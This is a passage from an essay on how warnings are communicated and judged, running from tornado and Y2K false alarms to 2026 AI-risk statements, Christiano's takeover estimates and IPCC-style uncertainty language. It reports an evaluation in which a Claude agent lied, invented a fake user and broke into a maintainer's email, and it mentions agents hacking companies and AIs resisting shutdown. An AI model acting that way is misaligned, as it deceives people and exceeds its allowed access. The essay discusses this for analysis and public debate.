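Other researchers have looked for this "cry-wolf effect" and not found it. JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter, and people overestimated the accuracy of warnings. Those who thought false alarms were common were somewhat more likely to take shelter. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) also found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether coastal residents left home when a hurricane approached.

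The evidence on floods is just as unsettled, and much of the work is theoretical. Yohei Sawada and colleagues (2022) built a mathematical model in which false alarms reduce a community's trust in flood warnings. In the model, trust mattered most where floods were rare, because people there had little recent experience of the danger. But they built the cry-wolf effect into the model, so it can't be evidence that the effect exists. Lindsey Barnes and colleagues (2007) questioned whether "false alarm" is the right description for many flood warnings. If the water stops one street away, a resident may feel lucky and listen more carefully to the next warning.

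The results of the tornado studies differ partly because the studies measured different things. Simmons and Sutter counted casualties, while Lim and colleagues asked people what they would do, and people may overstate how sensibly they would behave. Areas with many false alarms could also differ in other ways that affect how many people die. Together, the studies suggest that false alarms do some harm, but much less than in the fable of the boy who cried wolf.

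Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) ran an experiment that avoids some of these problems. Participants played officials who decided each night whether to pay for salt on a town's roads. Salting cost money, but leaving the roads bare when they froze cost much more. A computer gave advice, and the researchers controlled how often it recommended salt on nights that turned out to be mild. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, but lowering the rate slightly made no significant difference. When the advice came with the probability of freezing, people followed it more often and made better decisions.

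Giving the probability probably helped because it led people to expect some false alarms. Someone who knew there was a 30% chance of ice would not feel deceived by a mild night. This is a good reason for AI forecasters to publish probabilities, but people also have to see them, as the title of *AI 2027* showed.

The comparison with weather is limited because someone in Oklahoma can hear dozens of tornado warnings and learn how often a tornado follows, whereas people can't learn from experience how reliable warnings of extinction are.

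### The bug that people fixed

The Year 2000 problem shows how hard it can be to tell a false alarm from a successful warning. Programmers said that systems would fail unless somebody corrected them, and in most places people made the expensive repairs. Because so little went wrong afterward, many people concluded that the experts had exaggerated.

We would expect a quiet New Year's Day whether the repairs were necessary and worked or were a waste of money, so the quiet alone is no evidence for either view. In the same way, a vaccinated patient's good health is no evidence about the vaccine unless we know what happened to people who didn't have it.

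An unrepaired hospital computer in Sheffield, in the north of England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women because of a date fault, and more than 150 of them received the wrong risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Engineers had also set the clocks forward on test machines and watched programs fail. This is strong evidence that the fault was real. The sceptics' best evidence is that countries such as Italy and Russia, which had prepared much less, also got through the night without disaster. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and benefited from corrected software bought from abroad. Both sides may be partly right. The fault would have caused a lot of trouble, but some of the money went on systems that could have waited.

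People who prevent a disaster seldom get much credit for it. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on disaster preparation. The public hasn't given the programmers much credit either. In the *AI 2040* party scene that Wennerberg quotes, older guests associate the bug with a good excuse to celebrate.

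If governments slow AI down and nothing terrible happens, critics will say the danger was imaginary, and campaigners will say they averted it. Settling the argument would take evidence of real danger, such as a system that behaved dangerously in a controlled test before its developers corrected it. Companies that keep such results secret now will make it harder to tell later whether the warnings were justified.

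### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and was leaving the industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

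Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was more specific than the summaries of it. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, but he did not call it a sham. He also said that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they thought a rival would go faster if they stopped, and that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

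Evan Hubinger replied the next day that Coxon was correct, and gave his figure of more than 10% for human extinction within a decade. He credited Anthropic with good intentions, but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on course to find one. The two statements differ more than many reports suggested. Coxon said what the people building AI believed could happen by about 2030, while Hubinger gave his own estimate for a period ending in 2036. Hubinger did not show how he reached his figure, although it sounds precise.

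The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Supporters were most impressed by who agreed with the warning. In *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Hopkins (2026) told newsletter subscribers that the endorsement from inside the company was what mattered. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable".

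Critics of the industry objected to what had impressed the supporters. Ball found it odd that a junior researcher had set off such a panic by repeating what others had said for years. He complained that journalists deferred to the people who build AI, and quoted the linguist Emily Bender, who lamented "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". Lennard called the executives' later warnings "millenarian narratives" and thought their timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing.

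In *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher*, Bolt (2026) wrote on the conservative site Townhall that the affair had become "a lot more complicated". President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" within a week of the resignation.

Other politicians were more receptive. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon and said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, quotes a House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". In Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen calls for mandatory safeguards and testing. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) makes the strongest claim, crediting the post with uniting three senators from opposite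 ends of the AI debate behind one bill after ten years of hearings had failed to do so.

### Did the post change anything?

Coxon and Hubinger talked about everyone dying, and within days Congress was talking about it too. The episode can't prove that apocalyptic language works, for several reasons.

Polls from before and after the resignation asked different questions.

| Date | What people said about AI | Share | Reported by |
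|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| May–June 2026 | Likely to make humanity extinct | 27% | Jain |
| September 2026 | Could end humanity | 63% | Common Dreams |
| September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that it could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

The differences between these polls don't justify claims that fear rose or fell, because it is much easier to be "somewhat concerned" about a possibility than to call it likely, and one of the polls covered only registered voters. Without those caveats, comparing the second row with the last would suggest that fear had nearly tripled, and comparing the first two would suggest that it had halved during the months before Coxon resigned.

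The Quinnipiac poll repeated one useful question from March. In late September, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters describe as little changed. So the episode had no visible effect on that opinion, although a person could easily fear for humanity's future without expecting their own daily life to get worse.

Over the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic had also disclosed break-ins by their agents. In the week of the resignation, the United Nations human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety. Senators who were already worried may have used the publicity to promote a bill they wanted anyway. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who held that view at 64% in October, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow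 development but not stop it. Both measured opinion after all these events, not just the resignation.

Even if the posts did have an effect, nobody knows which part of them caused it. Besides using frightening words, Coxon gave up his job, and Hubinger not only gave a number but also confirmed an accusation against his own employer. Frightening words from an insider are evidently not enough, because Hinton and others had left AI companies with similar warnings without causing the same reaction. It is also unfair to judge a style of warning by its most famous example, since people post alarming things about AI every day and nearly all of those posts get almost no attention.

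Trust is the hardest outcome of the episode to judge. Coxon warned that AI companies were behaving irresponsibly, so anyone who believed him should have distrusted their leaders. The finding that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in those leaders therefore doesn't show that he lacked credibility. To find out whether people trusted Coxon, a pollster would have had to ask about him.

### Too calm to be believed

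Wennerberg complains that some people who warn of AI catastrophe are not excited enough, whereas critics who compare such warnings with doomsday preaching usually complain of too much excitement. He thinks Hubinger mentioned human extinction, with an exclamation mark, as though it were a "fun little factoid". Buck Shlegeris had the opposite problem in November, when he buried his own estimate among "paragraphs of dry qualifiers". Joe Bernstein, a *New York Times* reporter, also wondered what someone was thinking who expected an apocalypse and responded with a long, carefully worded post.

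Wennerberg, who doesn't doubt the researchers' sincerity, suggests that they have trained themselves to stay calm because they take the danger seriously, and that this discipline looks bizarre to everyone else. Their calm makes people doubt that they mean what they say, but sounding frightened invites comparison with a cult.

The two complaints concern different parts of trust. Hedged, technical language may make a speaker seem competent, and visible distress may make a speaker seem honest. Another untested question is whether calm wording makes people who warn about AI seem insincere. Wennerberg and Bernstein are unusually attentive readers, and 100 million others may have reacted differently.

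Research on climate scientists suggests that conduct may matter more than tone. Shahzeen Attari and colleagues (2016) told Americans about a researcher who advised people to use less energy. When they added that the researcher had a large carbon footprint at home, participants found the researcher less credible and were less willing to follow the advice. Coxon thought the work was reckless and gave it up, so his conduct matched his message. Hubinger's conduct was harder for strangers to interpret because he stayed at a company that he said had no plan for the danger. He may have excellent reasons for staying, but readers had to know them already to find his post convincing.

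Calm people can still be persuasive about mortal danger. Passengers believe a pilot who quietly tells them to brace for impact, partly because the pilot is an expert and will be in the same crash, but also because the instruction fits the emergency. If Hubinger is right, he faces the same danger as everyone else, but in his post he gave readers a probability and did not ask them to do anything about it.

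## How to tell an evidence-driven warning from an eschatological one

Calm people and frightened people can both be right about a danger, so the tone of a warning says little about the evidence behind it. It is better to look at what the text commits its writer to. The cases so far, from William Miller to the AI forecasters, suggest eight questions:

1. Does the text explain how the catastrophe would come about?
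2. Does it separate what people have observed from what the writer expects?
3. Does it define the event well enough for others to judge whether it happened?
4. Does it give a probability and a period?
5. Does it state the conditions on which the prediction depends?
6. Does it name a result that would lower the estimate?
7. Does it list the writer's past errors?
8. Does the proposed action follow from the evidence?

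Eschatological framing presents a danger as fated, total and final, with a meaning that no evidence could change. A writer who thinks that way has no reason to state conditions or list mistakes, whereas an evidence-driven warning generally needs to. The results of these tests don't add up to a score, though. A text that fails them gives readers little basis for judging its claims, but it may still be right, and sound warnings have failed each of them.

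### Failing the tests, and failing them while right

Dorothy Martin failed the first test because nothing except her word connected her messages to a flood. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) reaches a conclusion as dire as any prophet's, but it follows the usual steps from more capable machines to unintended goals, and a reader can dispute any of them. A warning without a known mechanism can still be true, however. In December 1961 the Australian doctor William McBride wrote to *The Lancet* that he was seeing severe deformities in babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide. He couldn't say how the drug caused them, and scientists did not identify the protein it binds to until 2010. Waiting for that explanation before acting would have let the drug harm more children.

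Writers fail the second test when they describe past events and expected ones in the same tense, so that readers can't see where the evidence stops. Government forecasters in Louisiana did this the day before Hurricane Katrina struck. They wrote that most of the area "will be uninhabitable for weeks" and predicted "human suffering incredible by modern standards". They were right not to separate the satellite measurements from their expectations about roofs and drinking water, because people had only one day left to get out.

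"Extinction", the most frightening word in these warnings, is also one of the clearest, so it does well on the third test. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) chose to write about human extinction instead of catastrophe in general, partly because extinction is relatively concrete. "Doom" and "disaster" are much vaguer, and a writer who doesn't define them can later claim that almost any outcome proved the warning right. However, some real dangers are hard to define at first. When American health officials reported a rare pneumonia in five young men in Los Angeles in June 1981, they had no name for the underlying disease, AIDS, and couldn't have said what would count as an epidemic of it.

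Even professionals disagree about what vague probability words mean. In 1951 American intelligence analysts agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. A number without a time frame isn't much clearer. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton as giving a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years, and elsewhere as putting the existential threat at more than 50%, with no time frame. A listener can't tell whether he had changed his mind or was answering a different question.

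Yet people can have excellent reasons for alarm without being able to quantify the risk. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986, the engineer Roger Boisjoly argued that cold weather would stop the rubber seals in its boosters from working. When others asked him to quantify his concern, he couldn't. The launch went ahead, a seal failed, and all seven astronauts died.

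Conditions are easily lost when people repeat a warning, as Jimmy Carter's was in the editorial that quoted him on oil. A warning is closer to prophecy if the original speaker never stated any conditions. Sometimes the condition is too obvious to need stating, as when a sign on an electricity substation reads "Danger of death" without adding "if you climb in". People who warn about AI can't assume that readers will fill in the condition, because many will take "AI" to mean the chatbot on their phone.

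The sixth question deserves the most weight, because a person whom no result could reassure isn't learning from events. The clearest way to fail it is to say that the dangerous machine is always the next one. Good answers are hard to find for AI, though. The obvious one would be to look inside a system and find no bad intentions. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, as optimistic that such methods can demonstrate that a system has the wrong goals, "but failure to do so tells us little". A chemist who warns that arsenic is poisonous might also struggle to name a result that would change her mind, but only because the evidence is overwhelming. Nobody has evidence like that about superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet.

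Roger Babson, an American economic forecaster of the early twentieth century, failed the seventh test and profited from it. According to *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026), his methods did not work especially well, but he heavily advertised the forecasts that had come true. People giving their first warning, as McBride was in 1961, have no errors to list. McBride's later career is a reason not to rely too heavily on anyone's record, good or bad. He campaigned against a drug for morning sickness, and in 1993 a tribunal struck him off the medical register for falsifying research.

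An action fails the eighth test if it would not affect the danger described, as with penance to ward off a comet. But people can be right about a danger and badly wrong about the remedy. In the 1840s, the reformer Edwin Chadwick correctly warned that filth was killing London's poor. Because he blamed the smell, he had the sewers flushed into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. Cholera killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848 and 1849.

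### Likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has worked on several of these problems for decades. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told its authors to keep two judgements apart. Confidence means how good the grounds for a finding are. It depends on the evidence, which may be limited, medium or robust, and on how far experts agree, and it runs in words from "very low" to "very high". Likelihood means how probable an outcome is, and each term stands for a range:

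| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Using separate scales for likelihood and confidence, a writer can call an outcome improbable and say how well supported that judgment is. The IPCC, for example, has called a collapse of the Atlantic's main system of currents this century "very unlikely", with "high confidence". The same likelihood with low confidence would be much less reassuring, because it would mean that scientists had little basis for ruling the collapse out.

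Several of the other rules would improve AI warnings. Authors should explain how they weighed the evidence. They should consider giving the chance of surviving as well as the chance of dying, because people react differently to the two. Before a group discusses an estimate, each member might write one down alone, since groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. This is good advice for AI forecasters because their community is small. Where one finding depends on another, authors should judge them separately. Yudkowsky and Soares could then say that they are nearly certain what superintelligence would do but less certain that anyone will build it.

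Applied strictly, the guidance would also keep many of the best-known numbers out of an official AI report. Authors should give a probability for an event only if their confidence is high or very high, and should describe the evidence and the level of agreement instead if they understand the underlying processes poorly. For human extinction by AI, that would probably mean "limited evidence, low agreement", and Evan Hubinger's "more than 10%" would have to be left out. That would be a loss, because readers ought to know that people close to the technology are thinking of one chance in ten rather than one in a million. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognise a similar problem and encourage authors to report improbable outcomes with grave consequences.

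Climate scientists don't always use the scales as intended. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed experts who contribute to the reports. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance always or very frequently, compared with half of the engineers, but the gap is uncertain because there were only 16 physical scientists. The experts also gave wider probability ranges for terms such as "likely" when the stated confidence was medium rather than high, although the table assigns each term a single range. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, notes criticism that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* adds that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgement rather than a process others could repeat. AI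 researchers who borrowed the scales would therefore still rely on judgement, but readers could see which judgements they had made.

### Reporting disagreement and keeping score

The International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, is the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries backed it. Its chapter on loss of control defines the term as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report gives no overall probability and describes wide disagreement among experts. Some find such scenarios implausible, while others think them likely enough to deserve attention because the harm would be so great. The report also separates what current systems can do from what a dangerous one would need, and discusses gaps in the evidence.

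A reader learns more from this about why experts disagree than from an average of their guesses. But "experts disagree" can describe a dispute over whether the risk is 1% or 3% as well as one over whether it is 1% or 90%. The chapter also appeared five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so its assessment of current systems is out of date.

Most writers fail the test about past errors, which public scoring addresses. Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of every numerical prediction in *AI 2027* with its result, and listed their own mistakes, including the faulty graph. They admitted that they couldn't properly judge one prediction, about the size of the largest training runs, because companies obscure those figures.

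Nobody can score a forecast of extinction in this way. Harford describes one attempt to get closer, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which involves the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest loss at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Within a few years it will be clear whether the smaller losses have happened, which may provide some evidence about the larger ones. But a system waiting for the right time to act might cause no small disasters first, as in the darker ending of *AI 2027*, where everything goes well until the AI kills everyone.

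Writers may worry that readers will trust them less if they are so open about uncertainty. In experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, giving a numerical range reduced trust only slightly. The topics included contested ones, such as immigration and global warming. Participants noticed the uncertainty, so overlooking it doesn't explain why their trust fell so little.

### What Paul Christiano said

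AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) advertised evening talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, hosted by Hinton. The lecturer was Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI on people's ratings of its answers. He runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He began with what he called his most important sentence, which said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years".

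The sentence alone gives a period but doesn't define "high" or "takeover". Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes what Christiano said next. He meant that AI systems with their own goals would be in charge on earth as humans are now, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the American military. He thought it "reasonably likely many people would die", and put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. Wells's subtitle, "AI will probably kill most of us", drops the condition and changes "many" to "most", which makes the journalist's version of the warning more apocalyptic than Christiano's own.

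A week later Christiano gave more numbers in an interview, Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. He thought the risk of takeover over the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers went full speed ahead. We can check whether this fits the coin flip. Suppose that "significantly more than 10%" means 15%. For the risk over three years to reach 50%, the yearly risk *p* in the second and third years has to satisfy

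0.85 × (1 − *p*)² = 0.50,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.23. So the figures are consistent if the danger grows, and he did say that much of it lies further out. They also expose him to being wrong sooner than most people who warn about AI. Someone who is undecided between Christiano's view and one that puts the three-year risk at 1% should, after three quiet years at full speed, give his view a probability of only about a third.

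"Coin flip" is an awkward phrase, because people often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to use "about as likely as not" that way.

Christiano's main short-term worry is the familiar one of AI automating its own development, as he explains in a passage quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that, as evidence, he described a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which a Claude agent posted malicious code on a public site. When the person maintaining the software got in its way, the agent lied, invented a second user to support its request, and broke into the maintainer's email. People have observed that behaviour, but the claim that much stronger systems would take over the world is an extrapolation from it.

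Christiano came closest to reading events as signs of the end when he told the audience that recent months had brought "roughly the things we might expect to see" shortly before something very bad. A listener would need a list of those things, written beforehand, to judge that claim. Mowshowitz observes that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. So he probably did not fit the story to this year's news, though a story that stays the same for ten years may also be hard to refute.

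Christiano has had at least one clear miss. In 2022 he gave AI only about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, half of what Yudkowsky gave it. He underestimated AI, so the miss doesn't suggest a habit of exaggerating.

The OpenAI board member's evidence only partly supports his proposal. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic. That is a good reason to improve security, but it justifies stopping the research only if stolen methods would let a rival race ahead just when the companies needed to slow down, which is a guess about rivals.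 He admitted that few people share his view.

### Applying the tests

The table applies the tests to Christiano's sentence, both alone and with the explanations he gave that month, and to four other texts. One is a Stop AI poster that Wennerberg quotes in full: "AI WILL KILL US ALL". Another is Marc Andreessen's claim in his 2023 essay that AI "will not destroy the world, and in fact may save it". "Silent" means the text doesn't address the subject of the test, and "no" means its wording or reasoning conflicts with the test.

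| | 2023 extinction statement | Stop AI poster | Christiano, sentence alone | Christiano, with explanations | International AI Safety Report, loss of control | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | silent | silent | silent | yes | yes | partly |
| Observation kept apart from extrapolation | silent | silent | silent | partly | yes | no |
| Event defined | yes | yes | silent | yes | yes | partly |
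| Probability and period | silent | no | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Conditions | silent | no | silent | yes | yes | no |
| What would lower the estimate | silent | silent | silent | silent | partly | silent |
| Past errors | silent | silent | silent | silent | partly | silent |
| Action follows | partly | silent | silent | partly | none proposed | no |

The extinction statement meets few of the criteria, but nothing in it is eschatological. It leaves out nearly everything, but a signatory could add a probability and conditions without contradicting it. The poster is just as short and meets only one criterion, since everybody knows what it would mean for AI to kill us all. But it says this "will" happen, so adding a probability of 10% would contradict it.

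Andreessen's essay is thousands of words long, so lack of space can't explain its results. He justifies his confidence by saying that AI is software and not alive. But he moves from what software is now to what it will never do, without giving a probability or condition. He also wants companies to build AI as fast and aggressively as they can, which would follow only if the danger were close to zero. He asked people who warn about AI what would falsify their claim, but didn't answer that question about his own.

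A reassuring text can do much better by giving a reason and the condition it depends on. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that an AI takeover is unlikely for now because AI agents are far more capable than they are reliable, and adds that this gap won't last forever. Other people can measure how reliable agents are. If agents become dependable next year and Skorburg is just as relaxed, readers will know that his view depended on something else.

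### Rewriting the poster

The poster's sentence can pass most of the tests if its writer makes it longer. The first change is to say which AI is dangerous and under what condition: "If companies build AI far cleverer than people using today's methods, it will kill us all." Readers now know that the chatbot on their phone isn't the threat and that people could decide not to build the AI that is. The new sentence is somewhat less shocking and too long to read on a poster from across the street.

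The warning next explains the mechanism: "Nobody knows how to make sure such a system has the goals its makers intend, and one with other goals would have reason to stop us switching it off." A sceptic can now dispute a specific claim, but the reader has to follow an argument, and many will stop here.

The writer can then add what has already happened: "AI agents have broken out of tests and hacked other companies. None has come close to taking over a country." The first sentence makes the danger sound less like science fiction. The second makes clear how far the evidence goes, though a campaigner will be tempted to cut it.

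The costliest change is to replace "will" with a probability. Suppose the writer's own estimate is 10% by 2036. The claim becomes one that people can compare with other forecasts, but it also becomes a claim that catastrophe probably won't happen. Adding the 90% chance of survival, as the IPCC's guidance would suggest, makes this plainer still. Last come a result that would change the writer's mind and an action that fits the danger. The whole text now reads:

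> If companies build AI far cleverer than people using today's methods, it could kill us all. Nobody knows how to make sure such a system has the goals its makers intend, and one with other goals would have reason to stop us switching it off. AI agents have broken out of tests and hacked other companies. None has come close to taking over a country, so the claim that AI could kill us all is still a forecast. I would guess there is a 10% chance of it happening by 2036 if nobody slows down, though no good model supports that number. I would halve it if researchers could reliably check a system's goals before anyone used it. Until they can, governments should stop companies from building such a system.

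This paragraph is alarming, although it would not work as a protest slogan, and a reader who disagrees with it can identify the claim they dispute. It omits past errors, which belong on a page that the writer keeps up to date.

### Objections

Campaigners can fairly object that a short public message has no room for a probability, period or condition. Cigarette packets in Britain have carried the words "Smoking kills" without any of these, and few people would call that eschatological. The warning works because a huge body of research supports it and smoking does kill about half of those who never give up. A short message about AI should likewise be backed by a longer text that doesn't contradict it. A campaigner whose full estimate is 10% can say "AI could kill us all", but lack of space doesn't justify changing "could" to "will".

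A second objection is that numbers can make a guess look like a measurement. Harford reports that Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, explains that this matters more in public than among forecasters because most people assume an expert's probability comes from a well-understood procedure, as with rain forecasts and the odds in surgery. A client whose financial adviser quoted a 0.05% chance of ruin would be angry to learn that the adviser had guessed. Even large surveys are less exact than they look. Henry cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in which the share who gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how the question was worded.

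Forecasters should be no more precise than the evidence allows, and should explain where their numbers came from. Christiano's "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" meets the first standard because it gives only a rough size. Valentine suggests saying that no good models exist before giving a figure, but concedes that others usually drop this caveat when they quote it. He also considers giving no number, but thinks this conveys hardly anything. There is good reason to agree with him, since Sherman Kent's colleagues used the same verbal estimate to mean probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

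Christiano tried another way to avoid the problem in his second lecture. Henry quotes him as saying that whether people think the probability is 50%, 5% or 90%, it is plausible enough that "we need to be prepared for" it. That works for precautions that require little sacrifice, such as better security or letting independent experts inspect AI systems, but not for those that require a lot. Someone who put the probability at 90% might accept a worldwide halt that would deprive millions of sick people of a cure, while someone who put it at 5% might not, so they would still have to argue about the number.

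Wennerberg's complaint raises an objection that is harder to answer. If Buck Shlegeris means his 20%, careful qualifications may hide the one thing his readers need to know. Hedging can also be cowardly, because a writer who qualifies everything is never quite wrong. But a writer can solve much of this by putting the conclusion first, without making the claim any stronger. Christiano did this, then spent the rest of three evenings explaining his conclusion. A doctor who suspects cancer does much the same when she tells a patient to have a scan this week and only then explains that the lump is probably harmless.
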